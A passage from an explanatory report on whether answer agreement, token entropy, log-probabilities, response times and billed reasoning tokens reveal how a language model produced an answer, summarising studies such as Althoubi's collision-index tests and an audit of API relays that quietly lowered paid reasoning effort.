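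Ding's main study covers harder questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1, with 50 samples per question. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect ordering). GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA-Diamond results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun with a recorded version, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate.

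The study's comparison of answers with and without written reasoning bears more directly on deliberation. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote a chain of thought, the accuracy of its majority answers on GPQA-Diamond rose from 52% to 58%, but average agreement barely changed, from 80% to 79%. On AIME problems, accuracy rose from 36% to 44% and agreement from 58% to 61%. Someone who saw only the agreement rates would have had little chance of telling which answers came with written reasoning.

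Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can also make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose that on a four-option question a model picks the right option 30% of the time, one wrong option 40%, and the other two 15% each. A majority vote over 64 samples is then right only about one time in six. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions.

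Bahuguna then grouped the questions by how many of the samples gave the most common answer:

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer correct | Llama-3-8B's majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama-3-8B did barely better than chance on this test, and high agreement between its answers was no sign that the majority answer was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, only the highest levels of agreement were a sign of correctness, and even then almost half the majority answers were wrong. Bahuguna couldn't find a mechanism that explained this and lists it as an open problem.

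In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate which wrong answers were most common for each question. They then simulated independent samples with the same preferences and compared the agreement among them with the agreement in other runs. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, a fixed preference for certain wrong answers accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. In five open models, it accounted for nearly all such agreement. But a fixed preference may come from recall, from a shortcut or from reasoning that reliably makes the same mistake, and the analysis can't distinguish between these.

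### Turning reasoning on in the same model

Models sold as reasoning models usually also differ from others in their training, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem with Qwen3, which can run with or without written reasoning using the same weights. The study tested the versions with 8 and 32 billion weights in both modes, along with two Olmo-3-Think reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without a reasoning mode. Each of the eight setups answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples.

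Althoubi looked only at the wrong answers and measured how often they matched. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The index is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random without replacement, are identical. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, with four being 12 and two being 15. The index is then (4×3 + 2×1)/(6×5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if they all differed. The index requires at least two wrong answers, so it leaves out problems that the model nearly always solves.

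| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The first three benchmarks are mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple choice. The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in 1,000 times. They aren't fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights. Only six of the ten increases were clearly distinguishable from zero individually, so the evidence is mainly that all ten comparisons changed in the same direction.

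The most serious alternative explanation is that the two modes fail on different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Those 25 are presumably harder and might have a more tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The share of runs that produced a usable answer differed by less than two percentage points between modes, so missing answers can't explain much of the effect.

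Althoubi argues that a preference for option positions can't explain the rise in agreement either, since the weights and options are the same in both modes. That doesn't fully rule this explanation out, because the reasoning text could strengthen such a preference. But the preference can't explain the rise on open-ended mathematics, where there are no options.

These results show that written reasoning can make a model repeat the same mistake more often. They don't give an outsider a threshold for detecting reasoning, because the index depends more on the benchmark than on whether the model reasoned in writing. The 8B model's index was 0.650 without reasoning on GPQA-Diamond and 0.263 with reasoning on AIME. The outsider would also have to know which answers were wrong.

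Althoubi suggests that the concentration of errors explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's study. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in that study had no reasoning mode.

### What this does to majority voting

If wrong answers agree more, voting should help reasoning models less. At first sight it does. Going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 raised the accuracy of the four setups with reasoning by 1.1 percentage points on average, and that of the other four by 3.5 points. But the setups with reasoning started closer to 100%, so they had less to gain. Althoubi divides each gain by the room for improvement:

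share of headroom gained = (accuracy with 8 − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, closing about 31% of the gap to 100%. Without reasoning, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, closing about 32% of the gap. Averaged over four setups each, the shares were 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more, which makes them harder to outvote, but it also seems to reduce the number of problems where most answers are wrong. These effects seem to roughly cancel. In the Qwen3 models, the share of problems with three or fewer correct answers out of eight fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. On problems where most but not all answers were wrong, voting found the right answer less often in the setups with reasoning (9.8% compared with 14.4%), but there were too few such problems to be confident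 of the difference.

Agreement was still a fairly good guide to correctness in both modes. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. On the other four benchmarks together, the figures were 0.869 and 0.805. The 32B model showed the same pattern, but when Althoubi examined the five benchmarks separately, agreement was a better guide with reasoning off on only three of them.

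Lucky guesses limit how well any such signal can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions for which it chose an option. If it either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the four options, the calculation used for two-hop questions implies that it knew about 18% of the answers and that 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No signal computed from the model's output could then exceed an AUROC of about 0.74, because nothing in the output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Here "knew" covers both recall and deliberation, so the 18% doesn't show how many answers came from each.

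### Combining agreement with other signals

Combining agreement with other weak signals gave little improvement over agreement alone in Althoubi's tests. Althoubi trained a simple scoring rule on MATH-500 that used agreement, answer-token entropy, the answer's log-probability, output length, the number of hedging words and a probe. Agreement had the largest weight in every model. Compared with agreement alone, the combination raised the average AUROC by 0.012 across all five benchmarks, but lowered it by 0.0003 across the four it had not been trained on. It did worse than agreement alone in five of the eight setups. Log-probability was especially unreliable, since its weight changed sign in the 8B model when reasoning was switched on.

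Weighting the votes by these signals didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on every model and benchmark, 280 combinations in all, and none significantly beat an ordinary majority vote. In 98.5% of cases, the weighted and ordinary votes chose the same answer.

All these combinations were designed to predict correctness. Their failure suggests that a rule fitted to one kind of question may not work on another, but it doesn't prove that a combination trained to detect deliberation would fail too.

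### What agreement can rule out

None of these studies measured whether an answer depended on intermediate steps. Tan and colleagues, Ding, and Bahuguna compared agreement with correctness. Althoubi also compared answers with reasoning turned on and off, but as the capital-city experiment showed, a model can deliberate without writing anything, and it can write reasoning that its answer doesn't need.

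Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave four commercial models 100 GSM8K problems and asked for each answer both with and without written reasoning. Mehta counts a difference between the two answers as a sign that the reasoning mattered. In single runs, the answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. But this test can't detect steps that a model carries out internally, and it also counts random changes of answer. Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five reasoning chains per problem instead of one. The increase suggests a problem with the measurement, because the score is an average over individual chains and sampling more of them should not change it so much.

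Agreement can still rule some explanations out. If answers scatter at a moderate temperature, the model probably doesn't have one firmly memorised answer, though it may be guessing or reasoning unreliably. If answers to an open-ended question agree, blind guessing is unlikely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two random guesses would match only once in 1,000 times. Recall, a shortcut and successful reasoning all remain possible. A newly written question makes recall less likely, but then the evidence for deliberation comes from the novelty of the question and the correctness of the answer more than from the agreement. (Agreement across reworded questions is a separate measure, because the input changes too.)

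Agreement also describes a set of runs, not any one answer. Moon's five calls to Claude Sonnet 5 differed widely in cost. Even if they had all returned the same number, the model could have calculated at length in some and guessed in others.

A direct test would need to label each answer as deliberated or reflexive, using evidence from inside an open model. For two-step questions that the model answers immediately, researchers could clamp the bridge entity to identify deliberated answers and use whole-state replacement to look for reflexive ones. For answers with a written chain, they would have to change an intermediate result in both the text and the model's internal copy, separately in each run. They could then calculate how well agreement separates the two groups among equally difficult questions. The capital-city questions would be a poor choice because Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly all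 of them correctly, leaving very little disagreement to measure.

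## What does token entropy reveal about how an answer was produced?

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but it takes many runs. Token probabilities give related information from a single run, if the provider returns them. Their entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer, which suggests the model is confident, and high when the probability is spread over many answers, which suggests it is guessing. Neither pattern shows whether the model worked through any steps, and the entropy depends heavily on where in the response it is measured.

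### Entropy and log-probability

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, ln p. It is zero for a token that was certain and becomes more negative the less likely the token was. Token entropy describes how spread out the probabilities of all possible next tokens are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy here is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an even choice among four has 1.39.

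Suppose a model is about to give the chemical symbol for gold, with 98% on "Au" and 2% on "Ag". The entropy is 0.10 nats. If the software draws "Au", the log-probability is −0.02, and if it draws "Ag", it is −3.91. The entropy is 0.10 either way, because it describes the choice and not the outcome. (Semantic entropy applies the same formula to groups of whole answers.)

Researchers measure token entropy at three different points, and a low value means something different at each:

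| Measurement | What comes before the token | What a low value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy across a reasoning trace | The question and part of the chain of thought | The next piece of text was predictable |
| Entropy at the first answer token | The question and the whole chain | The question and the chain together point to one answer |
| Entropy of a direct answer | The question only | The model favours one answer without writing anything |

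When a model answers directly in one token, the entropy at that token is the exact entropy of its answers, which repeated sampling can only estimate. After a chain of thought, the entropy at the answer token can differ widely from the entropy across repeated samples. Suppose a model writes ten chains for the same problem. Six end in 12 and four end in 15, and each time the model gives its own chain's answer a probability of 99%. The entropy at the first answer token is then only 0.06 nats in every run, but the entropy over the ten answers is 0.67 nats, almost that of a coin toss. The token entropy is calculated after a single chain, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that another chain would have led to a different answer.

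### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can make all three measurements, but customers of commercial services often can't. OpenAI, for example, returns token probabilities for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only when reasoning is switched off. Customers can therefore measure the entropy of a direct answer or of any working in the visible reply, but not of hidden reasoning or the answers that follow it.

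Entropy also requires the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. In one customer's tests, every model returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but GPT-5.2 and later models gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another customer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives.

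Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. The feature shows which words the model nearly chose, but not how it reached an answer, so Dong (2025) goes too far in the announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, by calling the model's reasoning "no longer a black box". The feature seems to be missing from newer models. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer thread, quotes an error message that it "is not supported" for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a customer reports the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked. None of these posts covers Gemini 4.

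### Forking tokens

Most tokens in a chain of thought are highly predictable. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two options.

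The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mainly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go in different directions after them.

To test this, the researchers changed the temperature separately for forking tokens, which are above the 0.672 entropy threshold, and for the tokens below it. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt performance on the AIME problems much more than lowering it for the rest. Raising it for the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse results than raising it for forking tokens. But part of this contrast follows from defining the two groups by entropy. Lowering the temperature barely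 affects a token that is already almost certain, while raising it enough introduces errors into words and equations that have only one correct continuation.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. Wang and colleagues applied this training only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, Qwen3-8B did about as well, and Qwen3-32B scored 11 percentage points higher on the 2025 AIME. Training only on the other 80% worked much worse.

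Forking tokens therefore seem to influence where a solution goes. But high entropy over the next word does not necessarily mean that the answer is still open. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the options for "New World Order" three times with its internal preference already fixed, its probabilities could still have been split between "Hmm" and "So" as the start of the next sentence.

### Separating connectives from content

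A September 2026 analysis splits the entropy of each token into parts that distinguish these choices. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary in two. One part, the scaffold, contains 71 connectives such as "wait" and "thus", along with formatting tokens. Everything else counts as content. At each position the model then makes up to two choices: whether to write scaffold or content, and which token of that kind to write. The total entropy is

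H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

Here s is the total probability of all scaffold tokens. H_S is the entropy of the choice among scaffold tokens if the model writes one, and H_C is the same for content. H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between the two kinds:

H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The formula is exact for any division of the vocabulary. Consider two positions in a chain of thought. At position A, the model is equally likely to write a connective or content. If it writes a connective, four are equally likely, but if it writes content, one token is almost certain. At position B, the model will almost certainly write content, but the probability is split among about four numbers.

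| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of scaffold, s | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Entropy among scaffold tokens, H_S | 1.39 | 0 |
| Entropy among content tokens, H_C | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| Scaffold or content: H_b(s) | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Which scaffold token: s·H_S | 0.70 | 0 |
| Which content token: (1 − s)·H_C | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| **Total entropy, H** | **1.43** | **1.41** |

Ordinary entropy is slightly higher at position A, although the uncertainty about content there is less than a sixteenth of that at position B. Someone using ordinary entropy to find where the model was unsure of a result would therefore wrongly pick position A.

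Papamichalis and Ruane measured how common such mismatches are in small open models. These are the results for models writing their own chains of thought. The last column shows how many of the 20% of positions with the highest total entropy are also in the top 20% for content entropy:

| Model and test | Scaffold or content | Which scaffold token | Which content token | Overlap of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
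| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 11% | 12% | 77% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 20% | 12% | 69% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, GSM8K | 20% | 18% | 62% | 57% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, MATH-500 | 19% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

In R1-Distill-1.5B, the only one of these models trained to write long reasoning, connectives and formatting account for nearly two-fifths of the entropy. The overlap for the basic Qwen2.5 model is below the 20% that two unrelated rankings would give.

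The choice of connective can affect what comes next. "So" tends to introduce a result, while "wait" often introduces an objection. Papamichalis and Ruane tried different connectives at the same point in R1-Distill-1.5B's reasoning and compared the content that followed. Knowing the connective reduced the uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats, slightly more than the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds would. Some of the model's strategy may therefore lie in its choice of connectives, so it would be a mistake to discard them.

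All the models in this study have 3 billion weights or fewer, and other lists of connectives would give different shares. The audit also doesn't test deliberation. Uncertainty about content may come from an unfinished calculation, a guess, or several equally good ways to phrase the same step.

### Does high entropy mark the useful parts of a chain?

If the thinking happens at forking tokens, a chain of thought reduced to its high-entropy parts should still lead to the right answer. Candussio, Scalena and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026), using mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions on six open models. They kept only some sentences of each chain, gave the shortened version back to the model and made it answer immediately.

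Keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest average entropy was no better than keeping random ones. For GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME, at moderate to high compression, keeping random sentences preserved 78–90% of the accuracy achieved with the full chain, compared with 60–89% for high-entropy sentences and 40–79% for low-entropy ones.

Selecting single tokens gave a different result, but only in mathematics, where keeping low-entropy tokens usually preserved accuracy better than keeping random ones. Candussio and colleagues traced this advantage to digits, which tend to have low entropy because there are only ten options when the context calls for one, and which contain much of the information in mathematics. The researchers then repeated the test, giving each kept token its internal state from the full chain. On average across the six models, recovering 90% of the original accuracy on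 the 2025 AIME required 9% of the tokens when they kept digits, 32% when they kept random tokens, 70% when they kept low-entropy tokens other than digits, and 78% when they kept high-entropy tokens.

Entropy seems to be a poor guide to deliberation. After "17 × 23 =", a model that can multiply will give the digits of 391 a probability close to 100%, so their entropy will be low. It would be just as low if the model had memorised the product. The tokens that most clearly result from multi-step work may therefore be among the most predictable in the chain.

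In this kind of test, the shortened chain may still contain the final answer, which the model can copy. When Papamichalis and Ruane removed the last sentence and every statement of the correct answer from R1-Distill-1.5B's chains, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.5% to 41.2%. Some of that drop comes from losing real final steps, but copying may still partly explain the success of digits in the July study.

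The compression tests examined what a model needs from a solution that is already written, while the forking-token experiments tested how it finds one, so their results do not conflict. A word like "suppose" can redirect the reasoning but be useless to someone who only wants the result.

Changes in entropy may be more informative than its level. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, found that correct reasoning chains had more and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next than incorrect ones. They then trained a model with a reward for such drops, given only when the final answer was correct. They caution that the drops don't verify individual steps. Entropy can also drop without progress on the problem. For example, it can fall from 1.43 to almost zero when a model writes "wait" and the next few words follow a set phrase. In a model trained with this reward, frequent drops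 would also partly reflect the training.

The entropy at the first answer token may be a better sign that the model has settled on an answer than the entropy of its reasoning tokens. Candussio and colleagues cite work by Xi Wang and colleagues, who found the entropy of the reasoning tokens uninformative for this purpose and preferred the entropy of the answer the model would give if its reasoning stopped at a given point. This can help a developer decide when to end the reasoning, but a model can settle on an answer by working it out or by giving up and guessing.

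### When confidence counts against an answer

Log-probability at the answer is an obvious measure of confidence, and one would expect more confident answers to be right more often. In Althoubi's six-signal scoring rule, the direction depended on whether the model reasoned first. A positive weight means that a higher log-probability raised the predicted chance of a correct answer:

| Model | Weight with reasoning off | Weight with reasoning on |
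|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

For the same 8-billion-parameter model, confidence counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. For the 32B model, the weight on confidence was negative in both modes, but much closer to zero with reasoning off. The weight was also negative for the two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and positive for the two Gemma-3 models, which have no reasoning mode.

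Althoubi concludes that log-probability predicts error when the 8B model reasons. The weights support a narrower claim, because each shows only what log-probability adds once the combined rule accounts for the other five signals, including agreement between repeated answers. Confident answers could still be right more often overall, despite log-probability's negative weight.

Althoubi's explanation is that a chain of thought usually commits the model to an answer before the answer token, so that token's log-probability reflects how firmly the chain committed the model, not how likely the answer is to be right. Bahuguna's results, which Althoubi cites, fit this account. When a chain led to a minority answer, the model was as committed to that answer as it was to its answers in the other runs, with a median margin of 20.5 nats. A margin that size makes one token about 800 million times as likely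 as the other.

Answer-token entropy was similarly unreliable. Within a single model, its AUROC for predicting correct answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was much steadier, with average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88 across the models, probably because it captures disagreement between chains.

On MATH-500, response length predicted correctness about as well for the setups without a reasoning mode as for those with one. This suggests that the setups without one still wrote out some working in their replies, so "reasoning off" should not be read as "direct answer" here. An outsider also faces a circular problem, because they would have to know whether the model had reasoned to tell whether a high log-probability is a good or a bad sign.

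### Why low entropy fits both recall and reasoning

A model that has firmly memorized a fact will immediately put nearly all the probability on it. A completed chain of thought also concentrates the probability, because the preceding text almost determines the answer. Once Claude has written that the last remainder is 0 and the one before it was 21, the words "the greatest common divisor is" will almost certainly be followed by 21. Low entropy at that point mainly shows that the model can take the conclusion from the text. Entropy would be equally low if the chain contained a mistake, or if the model could have given the answer without it.

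In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts for a direct answer in six older Llama and Gemma models. On three tasks with fixed answer options, the step-by-step prompts led to much lower entropy. Correct answers also had lower entropy than wrong ones. Some of the added certainty may come from format, since the worked examples in the prompts all ended with "So the answer is", and the models tended to imitate that phrase.

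High entropy does not rule out deliberation either. When Subramani's chain of facts started from Ulm, GPT-6 Astra was right 62% of the time. This implies an entropy over answers of at least 0.66 nats, the minimum if all its wrong answers were the same. That entropy seems to reflect how reliably the model could finish the chain, not whether it attempted one.

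## Do response time and reported token counts show how much reasoning took place?

Many services no longer return token probabilities for answers that follow hidden reasoning, but customers can still time a response, and most providers report how many reasoning tokens they billed. Both measures mainly reflect how much hidden text the model wrote. They reveal little about the steps a model carries out inside its layers, and they don't show whether the answer depended on the hidden text.

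### The parts of a response time

A response time is roughly the sum of four parts:

response time = network delay + queueing + prompt processing + (hidden tokens + visible tokens) / speed

The request travels to the provider's server and may wait there for a free processor. The model then processes the prompt, usually quickly because it can handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and generates its output one token at a time. According to *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024), each output token takes about the same time, so generation time grows in proportion to the length of the output and usually makes up most of the response time.

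*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its reply to a maths problem about a ship contained 326 visible tokens, and the usage field listed another 2,624 reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the hidden text would take about 26 seconds and the visible text about 3. At 300 tokens a second, the hidden text would take about 9 seconds. A customer who doesn't know the speed can't work out the number of hidden tokens from the delay, because at the slower speed 9 seconds would be enough for only about 900.

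Streaming, in which the service sends each visible token as soon as it is ready, helps in estimating the number of hidden tokens. If the 326 visible tokens arrive over about 3 seconds, the model is writing about 100 tokens a second. If the first of them arrives 26 seconds later than it does for a simple request of the same length, the model probably wrote about 2,600 hidden tokens first. This assumes that the model wrote hidden and visible tokens at the same speed and that nothing else delayed the reply.

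A long prompt can also cause a delay. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a method for estimating how many layers a commercial model has, using long prompts and very short outputs. It models the response time as

T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

Here L is the number of layers, ℓ is the prompt length, d is the network width, and α and β are fitted constants. Doubling the prompt length quadruples every term except α, so someone who pastes in a long document could mistake the time spent processing it for reasoning time.

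### Why latent reasoning usually causes no delay

A standard model runs every token through the same number of layers. When asked for the capital of the country that contains Lyon, it therefore takes the same time to produce "Paris" whether it first works out that Lyon is in France or goes straight from Lyon to Paris. If the service is stable and the provider is honest, a long delay before a short answer is good evidence of hidden text, but a quick answer doesn't rule out reasoning within the layers.

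Looped models reuse their layers several times. If the number of loops is fixed, every token takes longer by the same amount. But some networks adjust how much computation they do as they run. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes early-exit networks, which can stop before the last layer when the input is easy. A looped model that worked this way would spend more time per token on some questions than on others, even without writing any reasoning.

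The effect of extra loops on response time would be hard to measure from outside. At 100 tokens a second, a ten-token answer takes 0.1 seconds to generate, and doubling the number of loops would add roughly 0.1 seconds. If other delays varied with a standard deviation of half a second, a customer would need to run each of two questions about 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, the extra time would show only that the model did more computation, which could be a longer search for one fact. Outsiders also don't know whether GPT-6 Astra varies its number of loops.

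### What distorts the timing

Servers process many customers' requests together in batches. Zhang and colleagues expect response time to stay roughly proportional to output length under batching, but the time per token can still rise when the server is busy. Gu and colleagues point out that requests also share schedulers, memory and safety filters, so one customer's delay depends partly on other customers' requests.

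Speculative decoding weakens the link between token count and response time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one forward pass. If the predictions are right, the service produces several tokens in about the time it would otherwise need for one. More predictable text therefore comes out faster than other text of the same length, whether or not the model is reasoning.

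Prompt caching shortens the delay when requests begin with the same text, but its effect varies widely between providers. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had models identify a secret paragraph by asking yes-or-no questions. In the largest games, about 2 million tokens per game came from the cache at Anthropic, 1.3 million at Google and 127,000 at OpenAI.

Tool calls and routing also add delays. A model that searches the web or runs code has to wait for the result, and a customer who times only the whole response can't separate that wait from the time spent generating tokens. Some services send requests to different servers or models, so two identical requests may run at different speeds.

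Differences in response time can be larger than differences in the amount of reasoning. Grok 4.6 took 25.3 hours to play all of Potash's games, compared with 3.6 hours for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Potash attributes this gap to the volume of reasoning. In the largest games, however, Grok generated only about 30% more output tokens than Gemini, so much of the sevenfold difference in time probably came from something other than the volume of reasoning.

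### How well does delay predict token counts?

The closest direct measurements concern visible tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between output length and response time, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. It was between 0.987 and 1.000 for four open models on their own machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where output length accounted for about 14% of the variation in response time. Even without extreme cases, the API's time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%, so most of the noise seems to have come from OpenAI's servers.

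The researchers recovered some of the lost information through calibration. They sent their own test requests every minute and used the median of the last five to estimate the current delay and speed. They then guessed which of two labels GPT-4o had given a text, using only the time it took to write its explanation, and were right about 75% of the time. So timing can distinguish two groups of responses that differ in length, which is much easier than estimating the length of one response.

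The same noise would make estimates of the amount of hidden text less precise. If the time per token could be anywhere between 5 and 10 milliseconds, the model could have generated from 2,600 to 5,200 tokens in 26 seconds. The customer could still be fairly sure that the model had written much more than a short visible reply.

Very long delays are the easiest to interpret. Moon recorded a median response time of 17.8 seconds and a maximum of 482.9 seconds for Claude Fable 5 on the first 20 problems from the 2026 AIME. A twofold change in speed can't explain a 27-fold difference, so the slowest call probably involved far more hidden text, unless it spent minutes in a queue.

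Short reasoning is much harder to detect from response time. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts, recorded the reasoning tokens in each reply. Among replies with any reasoning, the median was 83 tokens for GPT-6 Sol and 48 for Claude Sonnet 5. At 100 tokens a second, either would add less than a second to the response time, which ordinary server delays could easily hide.

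Response time also depends on how hard the question is. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested models on logic problems that needed two to five reasoning steps. Both token use and running time rose with the number of steps, although the increase in time differed greatly between systems. In nearly every setup, wrong answers used more tokens on average than correct ones. A long delay may therefore mean the model struggled with a hard question and then guessed.

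### Relays that took longer to deliver less

Some customers reach models through relays, companies that resell access to several providers' models through one API. A relay can change the effort setting before it forwards a request. It can also alter the reported token count and delay the reply, so neither the count nor the response time is independent evidence of how much the model reasoned.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (November 2026) showed in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* that a relay can easily fake a delay. They built their own relay, so they knew how it treated each request. Gemini 3 Flash took 34.1 seconds at the reasoning effort the customer had paid for, 7.6 seconds when the relay secretly lowered the effort, and 31.6 seconds when the relay also added a pause. The providers' APIs accepted every altered request without an error or any sign of the change.

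The researchers then audited seven commercial relays with a test that checks whether answers at the reasoning effort the customer paid for are reliably better than answers at a lower effort. Twenty of 89 audits failed, and they classified nine of these as downgrades. The table compares the downgrades with an honest service at the same requested effort. Times are medians, and a score of 1 means every answer was right.

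| Model and relay | Honest service: time | Relay: time | Honest service: score | Relay: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, G | 4.3 s | 2.1 s | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, C | 11.8 s | 2.2 s | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, C | 9.2 s | 1.7 s | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, C | 24.9 s | 3.4 s | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, G | 28.5 s | 16.0 s | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, F | 28.5 s | 28.1 s | 0.95 | 0.90 |
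| GPT-6.1 Sol, D | 28.5 s | 31.5 s | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, E | 14.4 s | 22.7 s | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, F | 14.4 s | 29.7 s | 0.89 | 0.72 |

A customer who knew the honest service's response times could have detected the first five cases from timing. In the last three, the relay took longer than the honest service and gave worse answers. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Terra on relay E, which took over 50% longer and scored 0.53 instead of 0.89.

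The researchers inferred the label "downgrade" from the scores, because nobody outside these relays saw what they forwarded. The inference is weak in some cases. On relay F, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 at the paid effort and 0.70 at the lower one, and the researchers classified this as a downgrade. On relay B, it had similar scores of 0.90 and 0.72, but they classified this as an upgrade, meaning that the relay had run low-effort requests at a higher effort.

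In some of the apparent upgrades, response times rose along with the scores. Hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, took 1.4 seconds on the honest service with reasoning switched off and got none of the test problems right. Through relay B, the same kind of request took 21.7 seconds and it got them all right, so the relay had almost certainly left reasoning on.

Response times may differ little between effort levels even when a service provides the effort customers pay for. GPT-6.1 Sol took 28.5 seconds at the paid effort and 25.8 seconds at low effort, although its score fell from 0.95 to 0.67.

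### Settings and usage fields are claims by the provider

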